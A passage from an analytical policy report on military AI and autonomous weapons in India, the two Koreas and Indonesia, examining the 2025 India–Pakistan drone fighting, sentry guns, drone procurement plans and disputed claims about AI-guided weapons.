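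Over the next two nights Pakistan sent waves of drones into northern and western India. Ladwig quotes an estimate of more than 300 on the first night and about 600 on the second. Many were cheap decoys, apparently meant to make Indian radars switch on and reveal their positions. Pakistan denied these raids at the time. Because its public had heard nothing about them, the Indian reply on the morning of 8 May looked to Pakistanis like a new attack.

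The weapons India used in that reply were the most autonomous of the conflict. It reportedly sent Harpy and Harop munitions against air-defence radars, along with British-made Banshee target drones, probably as decoys. Wreckage consistent with all three turned up in several parts of Pakistan. India said it had neutralised a radar in Lahore, and Pakistan acknowledged four injured soldiers and partial damage to equipment. Dawn's *India's 'Israeli drone' gamble* reported Pakistan's claim that it had stopped 29 of the drones with jamming and gunfire. Pakistan later claimed another 48.

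Outside analysts do not fully agree on what India hit. In late May 2025, the Stimson Center knew of no commercial satellite images that confirmed strikes on the radar sites at Chunian and Pasrur. Ladwig, writing nine months later, thought open-source images suggested damage to important sensors there. Either way, if the reports that India used Harpys are right, it used autonomous weapons as the ICRC defines them, and it used them against radars, which is among the least controversial uses of such weapons.

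On the last night, Pakistan fired short-range ballistic missiles and larger, Turkish-designed Yiha-III drones. India struck at least eleven military sites, using decoys and radar-hunting drones to help its cruise missiles get through. Commercial images confirm damage at most of the airbases India named. A ceasefire followed on the evening of 10 May.

Little is publicly known about what AI, if any, Pakistan used. India's Press Information Bureau listed the wreckage India had recovered, including Yiha drones, commercial quadcopters and pieces of Chinese PL-15 missiles, but such wreckage does not reveal how much the software decided. *Deep Learning From Operation Sindoor* (Lalwani, Arya and Brostoff, 2026) reports that Pakistan relied on China for satellite intelligence, targeting inputs and data processing. Pakistan's counterpart to the Indian army's 23 applications may therefore have been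 at least partly Chinese.

### Every projectile, and 94%

The Indian government wrote that Akashteer "intercepted and neutralised every inbound projectile" on the night of 9 May. An army major who had supervised the system made the same claim in *Akashteer didn't roar or flash it listened calculated struck Kamikaze drones* (Bhatt, 2025), a news-agency report that put the accuracy at 100%. Taken literally, the claim is false, because Indian officials acknowledged on 10 May that drones had done "limited damage" at Udhampur, Pathankot, Adampur and Bhuj.

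The Stimson Center found virtually no visible damage to Indian military sites after 7 May, which is good evidence that ballistic missiles with large warheads did not hit them. It is weaker evidence about drones, whose small warheads may leave no damage visible by satellite.

Ladwig attributes the result to the whole network, not to Akashteer alone. The air force's command system and Akashteer combined radar, optical sensors, electronic intelligence and reports from civilians, while upgraded old guns and jammers dealt with many of the small drones. He also notes gaps in coverage against low-flying Pakistani drones along the border of Jammu and Kashmir. Another Press Information Bureau text is closer to his account, crediting India's "multilayered air defence architecture".

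The army's other famous number, 94% accuracy, is easier to misread because it refers to locating enemy weapons, not hitting them. ThePrint's *Op Sindoor is India's first AI-enabled operation* quotes Sahni as saying that software trained on 26 years of data and fed with live reports was 94% accurate in working out where a particular gun or missile unit would be on the border. A headline such as The Tribune's *AI enables 94 per cent accuracy in targeting enemy assets* wrongly suggests that 94 shots in 100 hit. Rediff's account of the same briefing gives the figure as "over 90 per cent" and applies it to tracking the enemy's sensors and the units they belong to.

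Judging the 94% figure requires knowing how close a prediction had to be to count as right, how the army learned the true position, and how often the units moved. If 90 guns in 100 stay where they were last week, always guessing "same place" will be right 90% of the time, and software that scores 94% improves on that by four points. If most of the guns move every night, 94% would be a remarkable result. Performance metrics for these projects remain classified, according to a February 2026 report by the Council for Strategic and Defence Research quoted by Financial Express, so outsiders cannot tell which case is closer to the truth.

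Even with a perfect score, the army would have only a list of positions, and no machine would have attacked anything. The claim is evidence about how quickly officers could choose targets, but it is only weak evidence about whether India is building autonomous weapons.

### A small budget line

A 2022 report by the defence ministry's production department allotted each of the three services Rs 100 crore (about $12 million) a year for AI. A Council for Strategic and Defence Research report put total dedicated AI spending at Rs 400 crore a year. The extra Rs 100 crore is presumably for the Defence AI Project Agency. However, another analysis, cited by Financial Express, spreads that agency's Rs 100 crore over five years, which would make the total Rs 320 crore a year.

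At the higher figure, dedicated AI spending is about 0.05% of India's defence budget of Rs 785,000 crore for the 2027 financial year. Bhattacharjya compares the services' allotments with estimates of $2–3 billion a year for China and about $13 billion for the United States, but warns that such figures vary. She adds that the government has announced more funds since 2022, though there seems to be no newer official total.

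The AI budget line is a poor guide to what India spends on weapons with AI in them. The Akashteer contract alone equals nearly five years of that budget. The state's Defence Research and Development Organisation (DRDO) has Rs 29,100 crore for the year, some of which pays for AI research. The civilian IndiaAI Mission, which works with the armed forces on computing, has more than Rs 10,300 crore over five years. Under Make-II, companies pay to develop the 1,000 km munition, and NewSpace describes the Sheshnaag as privately funded, so India could develop an autonomous munition without changing the AI budget.

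### Who decides, and what the commander decides

Responsibility for this work is spread across several organisations. DRDO had produced more than 75 AI products by 2022. The army's information systems directorate writes its own applications, the army's Regiment of Artillery is running the search for the 1,000 km munition, and state-owned and private companies build the hardware. India had published no national security strategy by February 2026, so these bodies have no public statement of what AI in weapons is for.

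India has a framework for checking whether military AI deserves trust. Its principles include reliability, safety and transparency, according to Kamaljeet Sehrawat, a member of parliament who spoke for India at the UN General Assembly's disarmament committee in October 2026, as reported in IANS's *India developing safeguards for AI use in defence through framework for evaluation* (2026). Testing for these is sensible, but it doesn't ensure human control, since a munition that finds and destroys tanks by itself could score well on reliability.

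General NS Raja Subramani, the Chief of Defence Staff and India's most senior officer, set the political limit in several speeches in the autumn of 2026. He said that no force could survive without AI but that "the decision has to be made by the commander". Mint's *'No force can survive without utilizing AI'* reports that in one of these speeches he also asked for front-line AI that works when communications fail.

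A munition that has lost its link can meet those two demands only if the commander decides in advance. Subramani's remarks, as reported, do not rule out letting the munition select its own target, provided a commander ordered the launch. He may not have been talking about munitions, since his examples in Zee News' *AI on the battlefield, $30,000 drones and no safe zones* were planning, logistics and intelligence, where an officer picks from options that software generates.

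A less senior general, Lieutenant General Harsh Chhibber, who heads the army's information systems, was more explicit. He told Bhattacharjya in January 2026 that the army follows both "human-in-the-loop and human-on-the-loop principles", and that fully autonomous combat roles were "in progress". On-the-loop weapons already count as autonomous, but the magazine explains "on the loop" as people giving a machine feedback to improve it, so Chhibber may have meant something milder. Indian doctrine, as far as anyone has stated it, requires that a human commander be responsible but does not clearly require that a commander approve each strike.

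### The case that India lags

Some Indian officers think the country is too far behind for any of this to matter much yet. General Anil Chauhan, Subramani's predecessor, said in March 2026 that India was "taking small steps towards AI" and had yet to decide how to use it (Hindustan Times, *AI will shape future warfare, help take quick and right decisions*, 2026). A retired head of the army's training command, writing in The Indian Express' *AI is reshaping warfare*, wants a data platform like Ukraine's Delta and software to coordinate swarms. The two Nagastra orders total 930 drones, while he wants five million by 2028 and notes that Ukraine is buying eight million this year.

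The conflict with Pakistan supports part of this complaint. Lalwani and colleagues found that many Indian drones used open radio frequencies that were vulnerable to interference, and they quote an Indian colonel who wrote that delays in moving data had hindered unified targeting. The army is still digitizing its paper records.

In NDTV's *AI Will Transform Battlefield In All Aspects* (2026), Subramani says that all three services have "progressed a great deal", that they already use AI in open-source and predictive intelligence, and that new systems will come with AI built in. These claims are modest and compatible with most of what the critics say. Lalwani and colleagues offer a better reason to expect change, which is that the government seems ready to cut procurement to a third of its usual time.

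Both sides mostly argue about networks, data and numbers. A country can be weak in all three and still produce a munition that recognises a radar or a tank. Weak networks may even make such a munition more attractive, because an army with unreliable data links gains more from a weapon that doesn't need them.

### How far India follows its rivals

Indian officials name both China and Pakistan as threats, though sometimes they decline to name any country. Sahni said that the army's AI tools were not aimed at any specific country and would go to every border. At the same briefing he said that China had given Pakistan overt and covert support and would probably do so again. Lalwani and colleagues found that, since May 2025, the Indian government has been convinced that China and Pakistan are acting together against it. They report an Indian assessment that Chinese drones probed the northern border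 while India was fighting in the west.

If India's programmes were a response to Pakistani or Chinese autonomous weapons, they should have started after those weapons appeared. Some of India's defensive purchases do follow Pakistani drones. Three months after the raids, Prime Minister Narendra Modi announced an integrated air-defence system for 2035, which should include counter-drone weapons. But the army already had a range of anti-drone equipment by May 2025, and its officers said they had studied the wars in Ukraine and between Armenia and Azerbaijan. They would have learned the same lessons from those wars even if Pakistan had owned no drones.

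The offensive weapons fit the pattern less well. India ordered the Harop sixteen years before its first drone battle with Pakistan. It received its first Nagastras in 2024, before that battle, and bought 450 more under emergency powers afterwards. The fighting changed how many Nagastras India bought and how fast, but the programme had already begun.

The 1,000 km munition seems to be a response more to China than to Pakistan. India's BrahMos cruise missile can already hit targets across Pakistan, but it costs about $5 million and flies less than 500 km, which limits what India can strike on the Tibetan plateau. A cheap munition with twice the range would help with both problems, and would also let India fire at Pakistan from further back. Exports are another motive. NewSpace launched the Sheshnaag in Saudi Arabia, and IG Defence has signed a contract with Oman for KAL.

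Most of these Indian weapons are meant to counter something other than a rival's autonomous weapons. The Harop is for attacking Pakistani radars, and the long-range munition is for attacking distant bases. Jamming is what makes autonomy attractive, as opposed to range or a low price, and Lalwani and colleagues say that in May 2025 the Indian military faced jamming on a scale it never had before. If China and Pakistan both renounced autonomous weapons, they would still have radars, bases and jammers.

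## What are the two Koreas building, and how do they react to each other?

The two Koreas are each other's main enemy, so their programmes should show more clearly than India's whether one state builds weapons because another does. South Korea has been close to autonomous weapons for more than twenty years. It bought Israel's radar-hunting Harpy around 2000, and its own industry then built a sentry gun that, by some accounts, could fire without an order. North Korea says its newest drones, missiles and torpedoes use AI, though no outsider has established that they choose their own targets. In 2023 the South set up a drone command because North Korean drones had crossed the border. Most later steps on both sides had more to do with the war in Ukraine and, in the South, a shortage of young men than with the other Korea's weapons.

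### The gun on the border

Samsung Techwin, an arms maker, and Korea University developed the SGR-A1 in the mid-2000s to help guard the Demilitarised Zone (DMZ), the four-kilometre-wide strip between the two countries. It has day and night cameras, software that detects and follows people, a voice system that can demand a password, and a machine gun. The army tested it at the border in 2010.

People have argued ever since about whether the gun can fire by itself. One of its engineers said in 2007 that a person should make the final decision to fire, but press reports that year also described an automatic mode. In 2010 the company said that the gun could watch automatically but not fire automatically. Both accounts could be true if the company had removed the automatic mode by 2010, or if it was describing how the army had set up the gun rather than everything the gun could do. Under the Geneva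 test of capability, a gun with an automatic mode that soldiers leave switched off would probably still count as an autonomous weapon.

As far as outsiders know, South Korea has kept a soldier in the loop, and it had good military reasons to. A human shape and a wrong password are not enough to tell an infiltrator from a defector, and a mistaken shot at the DMZ could start a war. Buyers of a similar Korean turret, DoDAAM's Super aEgis II, also seem to have wanted human control. DoDAAM told the BBC in 2015 that its original version could fire automatically but that customers had asked for safeguards, so an operator now has to enter a password before the turret will shoot.

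This is a real case of restraint by a state that had most of the technology and faced an enemy across the fence. But the army gave up very little by making a soldier press the button, because a fixed gun can have a cable to its guard post, so jamming cannot cut the operator off. A munition that flies a hundred kilometres into North Korea, by contrast, may lose its link just when the operator needs to make a decision.

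### The KAIST boycott

In February 2018 KAIST, South Korea's best-known science university, opened a military AI centre with Hanwha Systems, part of the conglomerate that had bought Samsung Techwin. The centre's announced projects included command software, navigation for large uncrewed submarines, and object recognition and tracking. A newspaper reported that the partners were joining a global competition to develop autonomous arms. In early April Toby Walsh, an Australian AI researcher, and more than 50 colleagues from about 30 countries announced a boycott. They would not visit KAIST, host its staff or work with them until its president promised that the centre would not develop autonomous weapons without meaningful human control.

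KAIST's president, Shin Sung-chul, made that promise almost at once and said the university had never intended to build such weapons. The researchers called off the boycott within days, and KAIST kept the centre.

The researchers who threatened to boycott KAIST in 2018 won a promise that it would not develop weapons that people do not control, but they had no way to check it. Software that recognises objects can guide a rescue drone or a munition, and the person who writes it may not know which. The threat probably worked because a university needs foreign colleagues. Hanwha and the defence ministry's own laboratories need them much less. KAIST still takes part in military research and will support one of the ministry's new AI centres, according to *Korea unveils 1st defense AI center to power next-generation combat systems* (Jhoo, 2026). That would break the 2018 promise only if the centre's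 work went into weapons that people do not control.

### Sixty thousand drones for practice

On 26 June 2026 the South Korean defence ministry published a new drone policy. Its minister at the time, Ahn Gyu-back, wanted every soldier to handle a drone like a "second personal weapon". News reports mixed up several large numbers that came with the policy.

South Korea plans to produce about 60,000 training drones by 2029. An early Reuters report, carried in The Jerusalem Post's *South Korea planning to expand its drone capabilities against North Korea*, put the total at 110,000. *South Korea says to train 500,000 'drone warriors' to counter North Korea* (2026) notes that the ministry later revised this to about 60,000, with around 11,000 due in 2026. The 110,000 may have been a slip for the 2026 figure. The government news service's summary, in SayHiKorean's *국방부, 드론 2만 대 확보·50만 드론 전사 양성…AI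 군집드론·자폭무인기 전력화* (2026), also gives 60,000 and describes them as Korean-made commercial drones for training. A ministry official gave Bahk (2026) the same figure, roughly one drone per squad, in *Korea launches joint drone headquarters*.

The "500,000 drone warriors" are people, as the same official explained. He said the figure was the size of the military. The forces have slightly fewer than 500,000 members, and army officers had called the number symbolic in April, according to Asia Today's *“드론을 개인화기처럼”…육군, 드론전사 50만명 육성한다*. Segye Ilbo's *육군 “드론, 개인화기… 2029년까지 5만대 도입”* reported a broader reading that also includes reservists and the civilian drone industry.

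In another part of the policy, the ministry wants more than 20,000 cheap, expendable drones, including both small loitering munitions and short-range reconnaissance drones. It also plans AI-based swarms and a long-range loitering munition called K-LUCAS, named after the American LUCAS, which the United States copied from Iran's Shahed attack drone. Jeon (2026), in *S. Korea to field 20,000 drones, train 500,000 'drone warriors'*, says K-LUCAS is meant for strategic strikes and suppressing air defences. The military hopes to field the first ones before 2030, according to 백 (2026), in *‘평양 무인기 침투’ 드론사, 국방드론본부로 개편*.

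None of these accounts of the policy specifies who or what will approve a strike. K-LUCAS would not be autonomous if it flew to coordinates that a soldier had entered. But air-defence radars can move, and a version that searched for their signals would be autonomous, like Israel's Harpy. The term "swarm" is just as vague. The software might only keep the drones from colliding and divide up the search area while an operator approves each attack, though one operator watching thirty video feeds would soon fall behind.

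The ministry's new way of buying will make this harder to follow. The official told Bahk that the ministry wants to field equipment first and upgrade it continuously, without defining every performance requirement in advance. The army could then add an autonomous mode by updating drones it already owns, and the mode would not appear in any tender.

Ahn also promised to use only Korean components, and no Chinese ones, for security reasons. The ministry had already said in September 2025 that its training drones would have Korean motors and batteries, according to Asia Economy's *Training 500,000 Drone Warriors... First Drone Demonstration Unit Designated*.

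### Fewer conscripts, more robots

South Korea had about 690,000 people in uniform in the early 2000s, 563,000 in 2019 and 450,000 in July 2025, according to a ministry report that a member of parliament released that August. The number of 20-year-old men fell by 30% between 2019 and 2025, to about 230,000. Army conscripts serve for 18 months, so year groups of that size can supply at most 345,000 conscripts at any one time, compared with about 490,000 for year groups of the 2019 size.

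South Korea's shortage of conscripts will get worse, and the army can estimate by how much because the conscripts of 2040 have already been born. The country recorded about 272,000 births in 2020, of which about 140,000 were boys. If each serves 18 months, cohorts of that size can supply about 210,000 conscripts at any one time.

The army aims to replace many soldiers with machines by 2040. About 22,000 troops now guard the line of outposts just south of the DMZ. Ahn said in April 2026 that AI surveillance would let the army cut them to about 6,000, according to Kyunghyang Shinmun's *육군, 대대급 자폭드론 도입 추진*. Two divisions are testing such a system. In the long run the army wants one that combines surveillance, detection and strikes, which raises the question about the SGR-A1 again, but along the whole border. Each remaining guard would cover almost four times as much of the line. If false alarms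 are common, a rule that a person must approve every shot will be much harder to keep than it was for a few guns in 2010.

On 14 October 2026 South Korea's army demonstrated a model for its other units. The Straits Times' *Robots first, soldiers follow* (2026) describes an exercise at Yangpyeong with 85 systems, some of them prototypes. Sensors detected hostile drones, decision-support software assessed the threat, and a laser and interceptor drones countered them. Drones then laid smoke while uncrewed vehicles went ahead to look for threats. Uncrewed reconnaissance vehicles and combat engineering vehicles crossed obstacles, and crewed forces followed. The army formed its first integrated uncrewed combat unit in January and a mixed squad of soldiers and robots in July.

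Apart from shooting down drones, the machines in this exercise mostly searched, cleared and hid things. Drone defence is the part most likely to become automatic, since a crew may have only seconds to react. It would then resemble the automated guns that warships have carried for decades.

Two days earlier Ahn's successor, Kang Shin-chul, had opened the first of five defence AI centres, at Pangyo, south of Seoul. It will train humanoid and many-legged robots to clear mines, dispose of bombs and look for dangerous chemicals. Jhoo lists the other four:

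- Yongsan, in central Seoul, will use classified data for command and control.
- Daejeon, with KAIST's support, will work on agentic AI, meaning software that carries out a series of steps by itself.
- Busan will work on maritime logistics.
- Yangjae, in southern Seoul, will work on automated target recognition for the air force.

Yangjae matters most for autonomous weapons. The same target-recognition software could both draw a box round a tank on a pilot's screen and select which tank a munition dives at.

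### Kim Jong Un's orders

North Korea's drone programme is older than its talk of AI. It goes back at least to 2011, when the North apparently bought American-made target drones from Syria, according to 38 North's *Current Status of North Korea's Drone Program* (2025). In 2014 people in the South found several simple camera drones that had crashed near the border. In July 2023 Kim Jong Un showed Russia's defence minister two large aircraft that closely resembled the American Global Hawk and Reaper.

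The AI claims began a year later. The Asan Institute, a think tank in Seoul, dates Kim's first explicit promise to put AI in attack drones to August 2024, just after he watched a test of the first ones. He ordered mass production that November. In March 2025 he oversaw a test of attack drones that, according to state media, used AI, and said that uncrewed equipment and AI should be "top-prioritized" in modernising the armed forces (quoted more fully in Sobhan (2025), *Kim Jong Un oversees tests of AI suicide drones*). In September 2025 he watched another test, of a series named Kumsong. 38 North's *Quick Take* (2025) reports that a parade the next month included four trucks, each apparently carrying six attack drones.

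On 3 October 2026 North Korea fired an intermediate-range missile from the Wonsan area, and Kim's sister, Kim Yo-jong, announced it the same day, according to The Korea Times' *NK leader's sister says intermediate-range strategic missile was launched during firing drill* (2026). State media claimed that AI guidance changed the missile's path in real time as it flew low on a "wave-like" course. South Korea tracked it for a little over 700 km, while North Korea claimed a hit at about 1,000 km, according to Outlook India's *Kim Jong Un Oversees North Korea AI Missile Test* (2026). South Korea also said that its own and American defences could detect and intercept the missile.

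Later that month the North tested the Zam-2.0, a high-speed torpedo that uses AI to find targets and guide itself. On 29 October Kim opened the country's first exhibition devoted entirely to drones, called for "absolute superiority" in the technology, and again named AI in uncrewed weapons as the top priority. AsiaOne's *North Korea's Kim urges drone dominance, greater military AI use* (2026) reported racks of small attack drones, a tailless drone that analysts took for a stealth design, and mock targets that resembled South Korean K9 howitzers, M1 Abrams tanks and radar vehicles.

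### How much the weapons decide

The missile claim has little to do with autonomous weapons. Software can steer a missile along a path that defenders cannot predict, even when an officer chose the target coordinates before launch.

The torpedo comes closer to being an autonomous weapon. Torpedoes have homed in on the noise of ships since the Second World War, and one that searches for a ship after launch would fit the ICRC's description of an autonomous weapon with or without AI. AI might help it tell real ships from decoys, as Lim Eul-chul of Kyungnam University suggests in Yeni Şafak's *North Korea tests AI-assisted torpedo system*. Pyongyang did not explain what it meant by "AI", according to the Associated Press (2026). The AP also quoted experts who think the North is probably improving its guidance software but doubt that its weapons can designate targets by themselves.

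Specialists disagree more about the drones. Yu Yong-weon, a member of the South Korean parliament's defence committee, said in The Korea Daily's *Not just nukes* that the Kumsong drones probably have "rudimentary AI that memorizes and studies target shapes". He meant this as a modest estimate, but a stored set of shapes is a target profile, so the drone would be an autonomous weapon unless an operator marked the target vehicle first. Hong Min, of the Korea Institute for National Unification, sees signs of an upgrade that allows fully autonomous strikes. Bruce Bennett of RAND, an American research organisation, thinks it is unclear how much of the flying in the tests was done by people and how much by AI, and guesses it was a mixture.

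The published evidence is not enough to show whether North Korea's drones can find targets on their own. By September 2025 state media had shown the smaller drones only in still photographs, with a target in one picture and an explosion in the next, and at least one target vehicle was partly made of wood. 38 North could not work out the drones' range or payload from the photographs. SBS's *김정은, 무인기 전시회 참석…600mm 방사포 등 위력시위* (2026) quotes a claim of 100% accuracy from the October 2026 exhibition, but the drones and missiles were shooting at targets on an island, which does not move, so a weapon can hit it using coordinates alone.

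The larger drones look even less finished. CSIS's *North Korean UAVs at Panghyon* (2026), a Washington think tank's analysis of satellite images, judges that they are prototypes or pre-production models without the advanced equipment of the American aircraft they imitate.

Kim also has reasons to exaggerate. AI fits his talk of "great-power status", and NK News' *How North Korea’s new suicide drones could menace the South* suggested in 2024 that the new drones might help arms sales. The autumn tests were probably also meant to gain leverage in possible talks with Donald Trump, according to ABC News' *North Korea's Kim calls for rapid expansion of drone technology* (2026). Still, 38 North warns against dismissing the programme as mere show, since the North has repeatedly turned unconvincing weapons into working ones.

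With its missile experience, North Korea could easily put simple shape-matching on its cheaper drones, so Yu's estimate seems the most plausible of the three. But no public evidence shows that this works against a camouflaged tank. Báo Mới's *Triều Tiên phô diễn uy lực dàn máy bay không người lái* (2026) reports that the exhibition also included drones on fibre-optic cables, which carry the operator's commands and cannot be jammed. An army with enough of these has less need for autonomy, at least at short range.

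### Russian factories and the lessons of Kursk

North Korea has sent more than 16,000 personnel to Russia since October 2024, according to South Korean intelligence. Many fought in Kursk, a Russian region that Ukrainian forces had entered. They did badly at first, and South Korea's Joint Chiefs of Staff estimated by March 2025 that about 4,000 of the first 11,000 had been killed or wounded. Ukrainian soldiers then saw them improve, and one captain told Michigan Public (2025) that they had gone from Second World War tactics to using drones.

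38 North's *Drones and Operational Shift* (2026) reports that North Korean troops learned to move in smaller groups, hide better, and use shotguns against drones when their jammers worked poorly. It adds that North Korean artillery, aviation and logistics units do not seem to have taken part, which would limit what the army learned about using drones with artillery. But *How North Korea is Modernising its Defence*, a commentary from the London think tank RUSI, reports that North Korean units fed drone reconnaissance directly into artillery fire and cut the time from sighting a target to shooting at it from hours to minutes. Perhaps North Korean infantry were calling in Russian artillery, which would reconcile the two accounts.

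The North Korean army has rewritten its combat manuals and uses footage from Kursk in training. In a March 2026 drill, drones scouted and struck ahead of tanks, according to the Sasakawa Peace Foundation. But most of the drones its soldiers faced in Kursk had human pilots. The soldiers learned what drones and jamming do to infantry. That may have convinced their commanders that autonomy would be useful, but it would not have taught them how to program it.

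North Koreans' work in Russian drone factories may matter more. Swanström, Szepanski and Huard (2026), in *The DPRK's War Dividend in Ukraine*, estimate that 12,000 North Korean workers and engineers went to Russia's Yelabuga plant, which makes a version of the Shahed drone, and learned how to mass-produce such weapons. The Asan Institute expects the number sent to Russian drone production to reach 25,000. According to RUSI's commentary, Russia is already helping North Korea make these drones at home. Swanström and colleagues are more cautious, and list local production of the Russian model among the signs to watch for.

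Russian specialists have improved other North Korean weapons. The North's missiles performed poorly in Ukraine until Russian upgrades made them more accurate and less likely to fail in flight, according to *Korean Peninsula Update, July 7, 2026* (2026), by the Institute for the Study of War in Washington. This is evidence that Moscow shares guidance technology, but the evidence that it shares AI software is weaker. Hong Min sees the drones' larger warheads, better optics and apparent autonomy as signs of Russian collaboration, but the North could have copied or bought some of these.

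ISW adds that the North probably lacks the targeting infrastructure for precision strikes. Its reconnaissance satellites have mostly failed, so it would struggle to locate a moving K9 howitzer far behind the border and send its coordinates to a drone in time. A drone that searches for its own target would be one way around this. North Korea may therefore want autonomy more than South Korea does, even though it has less of the technology. It would need a lot of electronics, which UN sanctions cover, and Bennett doubts it can afford enough.

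### One timeline

| Date | South Korea | North Korea |
|---|---|---|
| December 2022 to January 2023 | Plans a joint drone command | Flies small drones into the South |
| July to September 2023 | Opens the drone command | Unveils two large drones |
| May 2024 | Plans to more than double its drones by 2026 | |
| August 2024 | | Tests its first attack drones; Kim promises AI |
| October to November 2024 | Flies military drones into the North | Sends troops to Russia; Kim orders mass production of attack drones |
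| March 2025 | | Tests attack drones that it says use AI |
| September 2025 | Announces 500,000 "drone warriors" | Tests the Kumsong drones |
| January to July 2026 | Forms uncrewed units; publishes its drone policy | Ruling party's congress names AI among "special strategic assets" |
| October 2026 | Opens an AI centre; holds the robots-first exercise; tests a hypersonic glider | Tests a missile and a torpedo that it says use AI; holds a drone exhibition |

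The clearest reactions are in high-level decisions in the South. In January 2023, Jang's *Military Establishes Joint Drone Command* described the new command, a better air-defence network and stealthy South Korean drones as follow-ups to the North Korean intrusions. Yang's *Unmanned Drone to Monitor Kim Jong-un's Office* reported that by June the military had adopted a rule of sending about ten drones to Pyongyang if the North sent any more. The May 2024 plan to double the drone fleet also cited the North's drones, as Asia Economy's *Jang Hojin, Director of National Security Office, "Double the Number of Drones"* reported. This fits the pattern of reaction that Jervis described, but the South was reacting to simple aircraft rather than to autonomy, and it responded with more aircraft and better radar.

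South Korea's military drone flights into the North in October 2024 do not fit any model in which states arm out of fear. Prosecutors said that the president at the time, Yoon Suk Yeol, wanted to justify declaring martial law at home, and in June 2026 a court sentenced him to 30 years in prison over the operation. The government of his successor, Lee Jae Myung, has since removed combat units from the drone command. ISW's *Korean Peninsula Update, April 7, 2026* (2026) reports that three civilians, an intelligence employee and two officers allegedly sent drones north four more times between September 2025 and January 2026, and that Lee expressed regret.

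It is unclear whether those flights pushed Kim to build more drones. He ordered mass production a month after the 2024 incursion, and the order may have been a reaction to it. But he had already tested the drones in August, before the incursion, and his troops had just arrived at a front full of drones, which could also explain the order. The mock howitzers and tanks at his exhibition show which armies he expects to fight, but they do not show why he started building drones.

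Other apparent responses came too quickly for the weapons to have been developed in reply. Seoul announced its drone warriors on 4 September 2025 and Kim watched the Kumsong test on 18 September, but designing a drone takes longer than two weeks. In October 2026 the South tested a hypersonic glider within days of the North's missile, and the North then questioned whether the glider had worked. Each government may have timed its announcements and tests with the other in mind, but the weapons had taken years to develop. North Korea says it tested the Zam-2.0 torpedo more than 180 times over five years, so that programme began well before Kim's first promises about AI.

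The war in Ukraine explains more of what happened after 2024. Jeon calls the South's 2026 policy a direct response to the cheap, mass drone warfare there and in the Middle East. South Korean officials also modelled the new organisation on Ukraine's, in which specialised drone units gradually joined ordinary brigades and battalions. North Korea was learning from the same war at first hand. Two programmes that both grow because of a third country's war can look just like an arms race, which is what The Korea Daily calls this. But part of the war's influence on the South comes through the North, since Ahn also justified his plan by citing the North's progress with uncrewed weapons.

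The falling number of young men best explains the South's guard system, the mixed squads and the robots at Pangyo. The North has an army of about a million and shows no sign of a similar shortage. The South's decline looks like one of Richardson's constants, since no rival causes it, but South Korea needs so many soldiers only because of North Korea. The shortage of guards would matter much less if the North withdrew its army from the border. If the North only gave up AI, the shortage would remain, because the South would still have just 140,000 men turning 20 in 2040.

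Kim's claims could push the South towards autonomy even if they are false, because in an assurance game a state acts on what it believes about its rival. That has not visibly happened yet. South Korea's military often accuses the North of exaggerating, and it said publicly that existing defences could stop the AI missile. Bennett wants a stronger response, arguing that South Korea and the United States need their own autonomous drones to overwhelm the North's defenders and attack the systems that support its command and drones. Those systems would be targets whether or not North Korea's drones could choose their own targets.

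## Why would Indonesia want autonomous weapons, and how far has it gone?

Indonesia, the only one of the four states without a dangerous neighbour, has gone less far towards autonomous weapons than the others. By December 2026 it had agreed to buy armed drones from Turkey, built its own cheap attack drones and boats, and was testing an uncrewed submarine that had fired a torpedo. But apart from the automatic close-in guns that many warships carry, no Indonesian weapon has been publicly shown to select its own targets.

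### More sea than ships can watch

Indonesia has more than 16,000 islands. Its waters cover about 6.4 million square kilometres, including the zone where it owns the fish and gas but foreign ships may sail. Ade Muhammad of Indonesia's Defence University gave that figure in *TNI AL Parkir Kapal Perang Demi Hemat BBM* (2026), and said that patrolling so much sea with warships alone takes a lot of fuel, engine hours and maintenance.

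*Navigating Modern Warfare* (Pandjaitan, 2025), a staff-college paper that argues for military AI, lists what the patrols are looking for: pirates in the Malacca Strait, illegal fishing fleets, and kidnappers from the southern Philippines. Near the Natuna Islands, China's claims in the South China Sea overlap Indonesia's exclusive economic zone, and Chinese fishing boats and naval ships have repeatedly entered it.

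Dealing with most of these problems means finding a boat and then boarding it or ordering it away. A weapon that picks its own targets would be a poor tool for this, because a trawler fishing illegally has much the same shape as one fishing legally.

Indonesia monitors its underwater approaches even less well. In April 2026 fishermen, not the navy, found a foreign-labelled underwater drone in the Lombok Strait. A retired general, Jan Pieter Ate, said in Jawa Pos' *Jaga Choke Points dan ALKI, Indonesia Butuh Sistem UUV* (2026) that the find confirmed how little the country can detect underwater. The following month the navy received KRI Canopus, a survey and submarine-rescue ship. The ship carries uncrewed vehicles for mapping the seabed and can also look for mines, according to *Pertama di Indonesia, TNI AL Terima Kedatangan KRI Penyelamat Kapal Selam* (2026).

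The navy also wants to save fuel. In April 2026 its chief, Admiral Muhammad Ali, said that electric drones and uncrewed submarines would let it keep up patrols while the government cut fuel use (*Efisiensi BBM, TNI AL Patroli Laut Pakai Drone-Kapal Selam Otonomus*, 2026). The navy would still have this reason if every other state gave up autonomous weapons.

### Drones from Turkey

In 2023 Indonesia announced the purchase of 12 Anka armed drones from Turkish Aerospace Industries for $300 million, or $25 million each, including training and simulators. TRT World's *Indonesia buys Türkiye's Anka drones worth $300M* describes the Anka's autonomous flight, including automatic take-off and landing, but these functions don't involve choosing targets.

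Two larger agreements followed with Baykar, Turkey's best-known drone maker, and Republikorp, a private Indonesian arms company. In February 2025 they agreed on a joint venture to supply 60 Bayraktar TB3 armed drones and nine larger Akincis. The companies had not disclosed the price when Breaking Defense (2025) reported the deal. The Jakarta Post (2025) reported "up to nine" Akincis, so the final orders may be smaller.

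In May 2026 the same companies agreed to a deal for 12 Kizilelma jet-powered combat drones, with deliveries starting in 2028, according to Janes (2026). Airforce Technology's *Kizilelma UCAV deal to advance Indonesia’s air power, says GlobalData* (2026) adds that Indonesia has an option on 48 more. It also quotes a forecast that the country will spend about $2.7 billion on drones over ten years, nearly 70% of it on Turkish designs. The total averages about $270 million a year, or less than 3% of the defence ministry's 2026 budget.

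These agreements promise Indonesia some of the work. Under the 2025 deal, Baykar contributes manufacturing, technology transfer and training, while Republikorp handles regulation, infrastructure and the certification of local experts. For the Kizilelma, Republikorp is supposed to learn to assemble airframes, install avionics, certify weapons and maintain the aircraft. Chen wrote more cautiously in *Baykar, Roketsan Commit To Local Production In Indonesia* that the 2025 ventures "could lead to" local production.

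The announced tasks do not include writing the software that flies the aircraft or recognises targets, and the companies have not said whether "technology transfer" covers any of it. Indonesia could therefore end up assembling the aircraft without knowing how to write the software that makes it autonomous.

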